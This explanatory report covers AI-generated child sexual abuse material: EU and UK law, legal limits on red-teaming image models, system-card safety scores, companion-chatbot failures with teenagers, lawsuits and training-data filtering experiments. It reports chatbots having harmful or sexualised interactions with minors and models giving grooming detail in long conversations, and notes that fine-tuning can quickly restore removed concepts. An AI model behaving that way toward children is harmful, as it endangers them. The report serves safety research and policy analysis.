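A prohibition on AI-generated CSAM in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, providers break the law if they offer a system specifically intended to generate or manipulate CSAM. They also break it if they offer a system that lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate or manipulate CSAM without significant technical modification. Users who intentionally make such material with AI break the law too. For breaches of its prohibitions,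 the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European rule therefore requires more of ordinary developers than the British offence does, since the latter mainly concerns whether someone built or adapted a model for abuse. A company with no such purpose can still be liable in the EU if its safeguards were inadequate. However, the developers of many openly released models may escape liability if even a short fine-tuning run counts as a "significant technical modification".

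The prohibition probably doesn't cover audio on its own. It borrows its definitions from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which mainly refers to material that "visually depicts" a child and to "realistic images". The directive also covers pornographic performances, meaning live exhibitions to an audience, including online. Calling a live audio stream an exhibition would stretch the ordinary meaning of the word, though a lawyer might argue for it. A generated video with a soundtrack is covered because of its images.

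The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 to revise the directive. The agreement addresses AI-generated CSAM, deepfakes and AI systems designed or adapted to make CSAM, and adds offences of sexual extortion, livestreamed abuse and grooming. According to INHOPE, it still needed formal adoption in early December. Once it is adopted, member states must write the rules into national law, whereas the AI Act applies directly.

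A different EU rule allows companies to scan private messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse. It lapsed in April 2026, but the EU reinstated it in July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. The original 2021 version allowed companies to look for abusive images and for grooming in text, but did not cover scanning audio communications. Negotiations on a permanent regulation continue.

### Who may hold, train on or generate CSAM

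Kale and colleagues compare what different groups may do with the material, mainly from an American perspective and with imagery in mind:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
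| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for developers are narrow. American companies must report CSAM they find and preserve it for a time. In some cases they may also convert material found on their own platforms into embeddings (numerical summaries of the files) and train a detector on them. To access CSAM directly, they need to work with a hotline or the police.

The last row matters most for safety testing. Even a hotline is not allowed to prompt an image model to produce an abuse image. Police are allowed to, but Kale and colleagues warn that police may lack the money or technical expertise to assess models. Companies with the expertise are not allowed to run these tests.

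### How red teaming can become a crime

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail before others do. They typically send a model many requests, save the harmful outputs, share them with colleagues and use them to improve the safeguards. With abusive images, these steps could involve producing, possessing and distributing illegal material. Kale and colleagues note that intentionally generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with AI is illegal in the United States. Developers also have no standard set of test images for comparing their systems, because assembling one would require illegal material.

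Good intentions provide little legal protection. American law gives people who possess fewer than three images a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That may help someone who finds a file by accident, but it doesn't cover production and isn't workable for a test with thousands of requests.

British law has somewhat wider exceptions. Under *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, a section of the Protection of Children Act, someone who makes an image has a defence if they prove it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company could argue that its tests prevent crime, but it would have to prove this after being charged, and few employers would ask their staff to take that risk. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies are either legally blocked from such testing or exposed to significant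 legal risk.

Developers respond in one of two ways, according to Kale and colleagues. Some test lawful stand-ins, and others avoid testing for this danger altogether.

### Proxy testing and its weakness

A proxy test is informative only if the stand-in resembles the illegal case in some relevant respect. To study concept fusion, for example, researchers can train a model on pictures that show one of two features but never both, then ask it for both together. Kale and colleagues tried this with blonde hair and eyeglasses, and their models did combine them. A tester can also check separately whether a model can produce adult nudity and whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes. If it can do both, the developer has reason to worry about the combination, and nobody has had to request it.

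A safe result for the stand-in doesn't prove safety for the real concept, however many tests are run. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent attempts and the model never produces the stand-in combination. A common approximation puts the highest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of attempts, or 0.1%. With 30,000 attempts, the limit falls to 0.01%. Both limits apply only to the stand-in. The real concept may be more common in the training data, easier for the model to assemble, or sought by far more persistent users.

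Proxy tests can also exaggerate the danger. A model trained on data from which nearly all nudity was removed may readily combine hair and glasses but lack an ingredient of abusive images. Proxy tests are most useful for comparing methods and finding weaknesses, and much less suitable as proof that a model is safe to release.

### How far each modality can lawfully be tested

Testers in the United States and Britain have the most legal freedom when working with text. They can write messages as a fictional child, ask a model for advice it should refuse, and save entire conversations. But they need legal advice before requesting sexual stories about children, which may be legally obscene, or keeping detailed guidance on how to abuse children. In Canada, Australia and Malaysia, the laws on child abuse images also cover some of these outputs.

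Testers have similar freedom with speech models where the law covers only visual depictions. They can use an artificial voice, or a recording from a consenting family, to check whether a model refuses to clone a child's voice. Sexual audio carries the same risks under obscenity law as sexual text. American and British companies face few legal obstacles to testing their speech models for grooming or for impersonating a child's relative.

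For images and video, testers without special permission must stop before the model produces illegal output. They can run the request filter with the generator disconnected, which shows whether the filter would have blocked a request but not what the model would have made. They can also use proxies, such as a test with still images of glasses. Video needs more proxies than still images do, because the danger may come from movement, a starting photograph supplied by the user, or a combination of pictures and sound, and the glasses test covers none of these.

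When a tester sends a multimodal system a text request that is lawful to evaluate, the system may answer with a picture. Companies need to disable image output before they run such tests to avoid this risk.

### Should testers have a safe harbour?

Britain has begun to introduce a legal safe harbour, which would protect testers from prosecution if they meet set conditions. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create defences, by regulation, for people they authorise to test whether technology can produce prohibited material. Ministers may set conditions, charge fees, withdraw permission and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no protection under it until ministers make the regulations and Parliament approves them. Developers and charities such as the IWF could become authorised testers, according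 to the government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

The British scheme could cover more modalities than the image-generator offence does. An earlier version of the bill allowed tests only for generators of abuse images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that the government was widening the power to include other material, such as advice on grooming techniques. The final list of offences includes obscene publications, indecent messages and abuse manuals, so the regulations could also protect people who test text and audio models.

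The main argument for a safe harbour is that offenders already learn what models can do by trying them, while the people responsible for safeguards may not legally do the same. The Home Office memorandum points out that developers can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works. The EU's new rule makes restricting testing harder to defend, because a provider's liability may depend on whether its model reproducibly generates CSAM. INHOPE notes that national law can exempt authorised testing from the EU prohibition, but this leaves companies dependent on the laws of each member state. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions carry out limited evaluations under secure conditions.

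Other countries have exceptions that could serve as starting points. Canada has a defence for acts with a legitimate scientific purpose that pose no undue risk of harm to children. Australia exempts research of public benefit if a minister has approved it in writing. Neither country designed these rules for routine tests of AI models, and a developer would want to be surer that a test was legal before starting it.

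There are serious objections to allowing these tests. Successful tests create new abuse images, which could leak, and some might resemble real victims if the training data included recordings of their abuse. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to such material can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. An offender might also claim to be a tester. The Home Office wanted the power to create a criminal penalty because it anticipates that even an authorised organisation could seriously break its safety conditions.

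These objections are strong against a general exemption for anyone who calls their work research, but weaker against a licence for a few organisations that test on isolated computers, score the outputs automatically and delete them immediately. Some risk would remain, but such testing is the only direct way to find out whether an image or video model can produce the real material.

A licence also doesn't require anyone to test a model. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies whose models are most likely to fail have the least reason to apply. A mandatory scheme would need enough authorised testers to avoid long delays, and rules for models that change after release. Even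 then, a test of an open-weight model would cover only the version the developer submitted, not versions that users alter later.

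## How well do safeguards protect children from text models?

In developers' own tests, leading text models refuse almost every openly harmful request about children. They do worse in long conversations, where each message may look harmless on its own, and independent testers have found serious gaps in the products teenagers use. Part of the difficulty is that companies must both refuse adults who try to misuse a model and protect children, who can be harmed in conversations where nobody asks for anything forbidden.

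### How text safeguards work

Before safety training, a language model will continue almost any text. To teach it to refuse harmful requests, developers first train it on example requests paired with good replies, some of which decline and some of which help. The model then writes several replies to each new request. People or another model score these replies against the company's written policy, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The examples need to include harmless questions on the same subject, such as a parent asking about warning signs of abuse, or the model may learn to refuse the whole topic. After training, the model usually refuses harmful requests even when they are worded in new ways, but it sometimes fails.

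Companies add classifiers that score each request before the model answers and each reply before the user sees it. The service blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, points out that accurate classifiers require data on how offenders behave, which most organisations can't get, and that there is no public benchmark for comparing classifiers.

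To see why the whole conversation matters, suppose a children's chess site estimates how much more common each kind of message is in grooming than in ordinary chat. It starts by assuming that one in 1,000 conversations between a child and an adult stranger is grooming, and multiplies the odds by the relevant ratio after each message. All the numbers here are invented:

| Message from the adult | Ratio | Risk judged from this message alone | Risk judged from the conversation so far |
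|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the child's game | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Asks the child's age | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Asks who else uses the account | 5 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Suggests another app | 8 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Asks the child to keep the chats secret | 20 | 2.0% | 70.6% |

No message on its own suggests a risk above 2%, but together they suggest a risk of 71%. If the site considered only the last two messages, it would put the risk at 14%. The calculation treats each message as independent evidence, but friends who exchange ages also tend to exchange apps, so it can overstate the risk. A real service would probably do better to train a model on whole conversations. The site could also act before it is nearly certain, by showing the child a warning at 11% and asking a member of staff to review the conversation at 71%.

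The gaming company Roblox released the code for a system of this kind, called Sentinel, in August 2025. Sentinel compares short stretches of chat with stored examples of harmful and ordinary conversation, and tracks whether a user's messages are becoming more like the harmful ones. Roblox said the system had contributed to about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. These reports are evidence that Sentinel finds cases, but they don't show how many it misses.

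Chatbot companies can also combine warning signs from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that does this, called safety context. OpenAI tested the model with and without the safeguard on conversations where typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and reported significant gains over the previous model. The tests covered self-harm and violence but not grooming.

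Other safeguards apply to the whole account. Age prediction software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active and the age of the account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), ChatGPT automatically moves people into a teen version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. When the software misses a child, that child gets the adult settings. It can also misjudge adults, who may then have to give up some privacy by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document. Parental controls let a parent link accounts, restrict features and receive alerts, but a child can avoid them by using an account the parent doesn't know about.

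### When an adult misuses a model

Anthropic publishes child-safety scores in its system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. In September 2026, it ran two kinds of test on Claude Fable 5.1. In the first, the model received single requests in seven languages, some clearly harmful and some sensitive but legitimate. In the second, policy experts described a fictional user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user over many turns. A conversation passed only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout.

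| Model | Single harmful requests, API | Single harmful requests, claude.ai | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 99.89% | 88% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

The API lets other companies build products on the model, while claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat service for adults. On claude.ai, the model receives a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the conversation. This prompt raised Fable 5.1's conversation score from 84% to 100%. Companies using the API have to write their own, so a small company's homework app could score closer to 84%. Anthropic requires businesses that serve minors to add further safeguards, and its production classifiers, which were left out of these tests,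 would also catch some failures.

Fable 5.1 refused none of the legitimate requests through the API and 0.17% on claude.ai, so its high score on harmful requests did not come from avoiding the subject. Most failures occurred in long conversations, and in some of these the model gave operational detail on topics such as grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that these answers would not meaningfully help offenders because protective literature is equally detailed. That may be true of each fact, but a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can also select facts and answer follow-up questions.

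Anthropic found room for improvement in child safety in the preceding model, Claude Mythos 5. It addressed most of the problem through the system prompt and said it was working on a training fix for future releases. Mythos 5 scored 89% on whole conversations through the API, and Fable 5.1 scored 84%. The difference is within the margin of error, but the scores are no evidence that the training fix had worked by Fable 5.1.

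OpenAI's scores look lower because its tests are harder. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for two models released that August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies in 92.2% of test cases on sexual content involving minors, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 96.6%. OpenAI drew the cases from real use and chose ones that earlier models had handled badly. The results help compare OpenAI's models with one another, but they don't show that Anthropic's models are safer or how often OpenAI's models fail on ordinary requests.

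Neither company can be sure that its tests resemble real offending. Anthropic's simulated user does what a policy expert expects an offender to do, and OpenAI's cases come only from people who used its service. Kale and colleagues warn that test prompts may not reflect how offenders behave. They also expect the threat to change. They write that criminals have not yet adopted AI agents for child sexual exploitation, but that agents that can build relationships could make extortion possible on a larger scale. Detecting that would depend on the messaging service as well as the model's developer, because each message might look like ordinary friendly conversation.

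When a safeguard detects an attempt, the company has to decide what happens to the user, because a refusal alone lets them try again. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), OpenAI announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. ChatGPT now shows a warning to users who try to find abuse material, removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Specialist support stays available during the suspension. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

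Some evidence suggests that warnings work. Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated a warning and help chatbot on the British version of Pornhub and reported in 2024 that searches for abuse material had fallen. They couldn't establish whether all of those users had stopped or some had gone elsewhere. The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT, since users can move to services with weaker rules. The IWF has found chatbots on the open web that encourage users to act out abuse scenarios, and some of these services also display AI-generated abuse images. The operators of such services have no reason to train their models to refuse, so it is up to hosting companies and the police to stop them.

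### When a child uses a model

Companion chatbots pose the clearest risk to children who use AI. They play a friend, partner or fictional character and often remember earlier conversations. In a 2025 survey by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. The survey defined companions broadly, so these figures include some teenagers who talked to a general assistant as they would to a friend.

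A companion chatbot's appeal can conflict with a child's interests. Users return to a character that is always available and rarely disagrees, but a lonely or suicidal teenager may need it to disagree, or to encourage them to talk to someone else. Training a model to refuse sexual roleplay doesn't solve this, so developers also have to train it to avoid encouraging dependence and to recognise a crisis that develops over weeks.

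Refusal training also enforces only the policy a company has written, and a model that follows a bad policy will still score well on tests based on it. In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

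Meta then said it would train its chatbots to avoid having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

In October 2025, Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them on 25 November, but still let under-18s use other features, such as making videos and stories. The ban removes the main source of risk for children the company identifies as minors, but those who pass as adults keep full access. The company phased it in because it would end relationships that some teenagers depended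 on. A ban is easier to enforce and check than a promise that every conversation will be appropriate, and it is probably the better choice for products designed to simulate intimacy.

### How models and products perform with young users

OpenAI published its first separate tests for users under 18 in August 2026. Like its other safety tests, they use difficult examples from real use, and the scores are not estimates of how often the model fails in ordinary conversations. These are the shares of acceptable replies:

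| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

OpenAI highlights gains in some of these categories but also reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. If that applies even to the 17-point rise for eating disorders, the test set must be small. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, and its largest gains were again in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and challenges. OpenAI attributes the model's more consistent protection to building the rules for young users into the main stage of training that follows learning to predict text.

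Forbidden subjects are the easiest for a text model to learn to recognise. Eating disorders are harder to handle because an ordinary question about food or exercise can be part of an illness, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Emotional reliance is also hard to handle because a friendly reply that is harmless at first may be part of an unhealthy pattern after three months.

OpenAI also tests long conversations with simulated users of no particular age. In those on emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 84% for child safety, because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts whole conversations. If each message had an independent 96.1% chance of being acceptable, only about 45% of conversations with twenty replies would have no failures. The true share is probably higher because failures tend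 to cluster in a few conversations, but many conversations can still contain a failure when the message score is high.

On self-harm, the message score fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tested the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Anthropic's own results on suicide and self-harm show that a lot can depend on the system prompt. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of long conversations through the API and 94% on claude.ai, although the margins of error were wide.

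Independent researchers usually test products by posing as children. In 2025, adults working with the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes. The researchers chose characters and topics likely to expose problems, so this isn't the rate an average child would experience. But the results show that serious failures were easy to find before Character.AI ended such chats for minors.

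In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly sent 60 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to ChatGPT's underlying model and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The group used the API, so the result is little evidence of how well later protections on teenagers' accounts work. *MinorBench* (2025), an academic benchmark by Khoo, Chua and Shong, tested whether six language models refused questions unsuitable for children. The results varied substantially with the model and the system prompt, which suggests that testing a model alone can't establish whether an app built on it is safe.

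The most recent of these tests, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, rated the service an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. The service refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other advertised protections failed, and some became worse after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert.

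These findings are compatible with OpenAI's improving scores, because OpenAI measured the model's replies, and a model can respond well to a suicidal teenager even when the alert system sends no alert. The institute's overall rating involves judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, but the missing alerts are harder to dispute. A parent who assumes that no alert means a child is safe may watch the child less closely than a parent without an alert system.

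### What regulators and courts have done

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, blaming its chatbot for her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was a defective product. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025, brought a similar case against OpenAI that August, and the company introduced parental controls the following month.

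In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. California then passed the first detailed state rules for companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. At least every three hours, they must remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

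The duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company that avoids estimating users' ages could have fewer obligations than one that estimates them. Australia's industry codes leave less room for this. Since March 2026, they have required companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age check.

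### What is easier and harder about protecting children in text

Text is easier to filter than images because software doesn't first have to work out what a picture shows. Developers can also lawfully write many of the examples they need to train and test refusals, and a chatbot company has both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. These advantages extend partly to speech, because a service can transcribe it and run the same filters on the transcript.

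Text has no useful equivalent of the hash lists for known abuse images. Changing one word changes a message's hash, and most harmful conversations are new. Matching can help when criminals reuse a blackmail script, but it can't detect someone building a relationship with a particular child. Filtering is also difficult because a novel about surviving abuse, a lesson for teachers and an offender's question may cover the same facts. A strict filter can silence survivors or stop a child from learning that what is happening to them is abuse.

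The strongest objection to detecting harm across whole conversations is that a service has to analyse the private messages of people nobody suspects in order to find a few offenders. Even an accurate classifier will wrongly flag many of these people. Suppose a messaging service carries 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 involve grooming. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would read roughly eleven wrongly flagged conversations for each correctly flagged one, including intimate exchanges between teenagers. On an end-to-end encrypted service, where only the participants can read the messages, the company would also have to weaken the encryption or analyse messages on users' devices.

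Supporters of detection reply that services can narrow the search. If half of the 1,000 grooming cases occur among 100,000 conversations between children and adult strangers, scanning only those conversations with the same classifier would produce 450 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. More than four in five alerts would be right, but the service would miss every case outside that group, such as grooming by a relative or an adult posing as a child. Software on the child's device could also warn the child without sending the messages to anyone.

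The reply is more convincing for chatbots than for messages between people. A chatbot company's software has to process the text to answer it, and no second person's private messages are involved. Users, including children, still have an interest in who reads their chats and what triggers a report to the police. An alert to a parent can save a suicidal child, but it can endanger a child who is seeking help because that parent is abusive. Alerts therefore need a narrow purpose and an alternative contact, such as a trained counsellor, when the parent may be the danger.

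## Can an image or video model be made unable to produce abuse material?

No known method makes an image or video model permanently unable to produce abuse material while leaving it able to depict people. Developers can make misuse harder by controlling what a model learns and by running it only on their own computers. Most of these measures weaken or disappear once anyone can download the model, and researchers have tested them mainly on still images.

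Nobody can currently prove inability either, because that would mean trying every request and every way of altering a model. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, therefore measure how much time misuse takes:

total time = time to alter the model + (time per attempt × number of attempts)

Users can't normally alter a closed model, which runs only on the company's computers, so its developer has to ensure that producing abuse material would take a very large number of attempts. The developer of an open-weight model also has to ensure that altering it takes about as much work as training a new one. The researchers give 20 years as an example of the total time a developer might aim for. In their experiments, which used a harmless substitute for abuse material, altering a model took less than an hour.

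### Why deleting known abuse material isn't enough

Developers often train image models on huge collections of images scraped from the web, and some of these collections have contained CSAM. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of one public dataset. Its creators introduced it in March 2022, a researcher found CSAM in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version appeared in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train image models that are still popular.

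Removing abuse material from training data is essential because a model can reproduce parts of that data, so it might generate new copies of a real child's abuse. According to Thorn's 2024 guidance, such material also makes a model easier to misuse and can lead it to produce abuse material in response to an innocent request. Developers look for these files with hash lists and classifiers, but neither finds everything. If someone discovers abuse material after training, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it. Kale and colleagues note that this can be prohibitively expensive, and that whoever found the problem may struggle to persuade the original developer to do it.

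Removing all abuse material from the training data would still leave the problem of concept fusion. An image model learns which visual features go with which words, and it can combine those features in one image. A model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography could therefore combine what it learned from each to produce an abuse image.

A developer can remove one of the ingredients or try to stop the model from combining them. The second option would preserve more of the model's abilities, but Kale and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. One idea is to keep sensitive pictures in a separate store that the developer can disconnect. This requires software that reliably recognises sensitive pictures, and some pictures, such as medical images of children, don't clearly belong in one store or the other.

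### What two experiments with eyeglasses found

Two groups have used eyeglasses as a lawful stand-in to study concept fusion, in which a model combines features it learned from separate images. In one version of the hair-and-glasses experiment by Kale and colleagues, the training data included 4,000 photographs of blonde people without glasses and a varying number of photographs of people with glasses who weren't blonde. With 750 photographs of people with glasses, about 0.1% of the generated pictures showed blonde people with glasses. With 1,000, the share rose to 1.5%.

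The sudden rise suggests that a developer who removed enough examples of a concept could keep a model from combining it with others. But in a version with black hair, the researchers used a sampling method designed to draw out the combination. With only 64 photographs of glasses, 9% of the generated pictures showed both features, and with 250, 27% did. The two versions also differed in hair colour, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that rarely produces something by default may produce it often for a user who is trying to get it. The experiment can't show where the threshold lies for a commercial model, because its models were small and produced only low-resolution faces.

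In a more realistic test, Creţu and colleagues examined what happens when a developer tries to remove all children from the training data. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding images of children. The most sensitive method found 93.9% of them in one public collection, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. In a second, larger collection, it found 87.3% of the pictures of children. A more accurate method was available for that collection, but running it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days.

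The researchers then filtered both collections, discarding more than a quarter of all the pictures. An estimated 9,800 pictures of children still remained in the first collection, which had held 2.3 million pictures before filtering, and 519,000 remained in the second, which had held 34.3 million. Far more would remain in a dataset for a commercial model. If 7% of two billion pictures showed children and a filter missed 6% of those, more than eight million would be left.

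Next, the researchers trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, asked them for a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results. The table shows how many attempts gave a 95% chance of at least one success:

| Model | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, with ordinary requests | 12 | 9 |
| Filtered, with requests refined by software | 9 | 7 |
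| Filtered, then fine-tuned on pictures of children | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model |

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance in twelve attempts therefore corresponds to a success rate of about 23%. A filter that cut the rate to 1% would raise the number of attempts to 299, and a rate of one in 10,000 would raise it to about 30,000. Even that many might not deter someone who can leave a computer running for days. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that the filter in the experiment added no more than about ten attempts.

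Filtering made the children in the models' output look older. People judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven to eight for the unfiltered models. After fine-tuning, the average for the filtered models fell to about ten or eleven. The researchers also adapted models to reproduce the likeness of three child actors, and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering therefore offers little protection to a particular child whose photographs an offender already has. The likeness result is less certain than the others because only five members of the research team judged the pictures.

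Even a perfect filter on the training data wouldn't stop someone from adding the missing concept through fine-tuning. To imitate such a filter, researchers took an existing image model and a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended. The model couldn't draw the character from its name or from 20 different descriptions. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 200 pictures of the character, the model could combine the character with a concept it had already learned, and 87 of 100 outputs showed the character wearing glasses.

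The experiment tested filtering out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Some developers, including OpenAI, have instead reported removing sexual content, and the results don't show how well that works. Glasses are much simpler to add to a picture than the content of an abuse image, so real abuse material might be harder for a filtered model to assemble, which would make the results too pessimistic. However, the researchers expect larger models trained on more data to combine concepts more easily, which would make the results too optimistic. They also tested filtering alone, while a commercial service would normally check requests and outputs as well.

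### Keeping children and adult content apart

Thorn advises developers to keep children and adult sexual content apart in image, video and audio training data. The detailed version of this advice is for developers of open models, who should make "best efforts" not to train on both. This focus makes sense because they have little control over a model after release, while a closed service can also block requests and outputs. For models that make people look younger, Thorn recommends leaving out all adult sexual content, since such a model could turn a picture of an adult into an abuse image.

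Audio is included for the same reason. A model trained on both children's voices and sexual recordings of adults might combine them. But the eyeglasses experiments used only still images, so they provide no direct evidence about audio.

Thorn doesn't explain why its advice leaves out text. It can't be because text models are unable to combine concepts, since one of the studies Thorn cites in support of the advice concerns the kind of model that generates text. Its definition of adult sexual content covers images, video and audio but not writing. Separating material about children from adult sexual content would also be difficult in text, because children appear throughout novels, news reports, court judgments and medical advice, often in the same documents as adult relationships. A model trained without text about children could answer few questions about childhood, and one trained without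 any discussion of sex couldn't explain to a child what abuse is. Developers of text models therefore depend more on teaching the model when to refuse.

For image and video models, it matters which images developers remove from the training data. Removing images of children has side effects. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, one filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds and produced older women when asked for a mother. A more precise filter prevented some of these changes but caused others. Removing every picture of a person is more effective, but an earlier research team that did this couldn't get its model to draw people at all. Such a model might be useful for designing furniture, but few other customers would want it.

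Removing adult content is less of a loss for most general-purpose products, because many of them prohibit pornography anyway. It also protects adults from fabricated nude pictures of themselves. It mainly disadvantages people who want to make lawful, consensual adult material. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, which arises because a model needs the same or nearly the same abilities to make such material as to make abuse material.

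Filtering may also help people who never intended to produce anything illegal. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* examines how image models can generate abuse material against a user's wishes, which could expose the user to legal risk. Someone making an innocent request won't fine-tune the model to restore what the developer removed, so filtering can prevent accidental generation even if it fails against a determined offender.

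### Three generations of one image model

The best evidence about removing adult content comes from a natural experiment, in which a company changed its practice and outsiders could compare the results. Kamachee and colleagues studied three successive generations of one company's open image model. They searched a large hosting site for derivatives, which are versions that users have fine-tuned and shared, and counted those tagged as adult. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures:

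| Generation | Training data | Derivatives tagged as adult | Adult derivatives for each other derivative | Other derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Web data with little filtering | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Second | Adult content filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| Third | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The first generation had 199 times as many adult derivatives as the second, but it also had about 80 times as many other derivatives, because users made few derivatives of any kind from the second. The ratio of adult to other derivatives was only about two and a half times as high in the first generation as in the second, and about three and a half times as high as in the third.

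Low overall use could have had causes unrelated to filtering. The second generation used a different component to interpret requests, and users complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. It also came out only a few months after the first, when many people had already built tools and derivatives for the older version. But some users said they abandoned it because it couldn't produce adult content. If many others left for the same reason, the filter itself reduced overall use, and dividing by overall use understates the filter's success.

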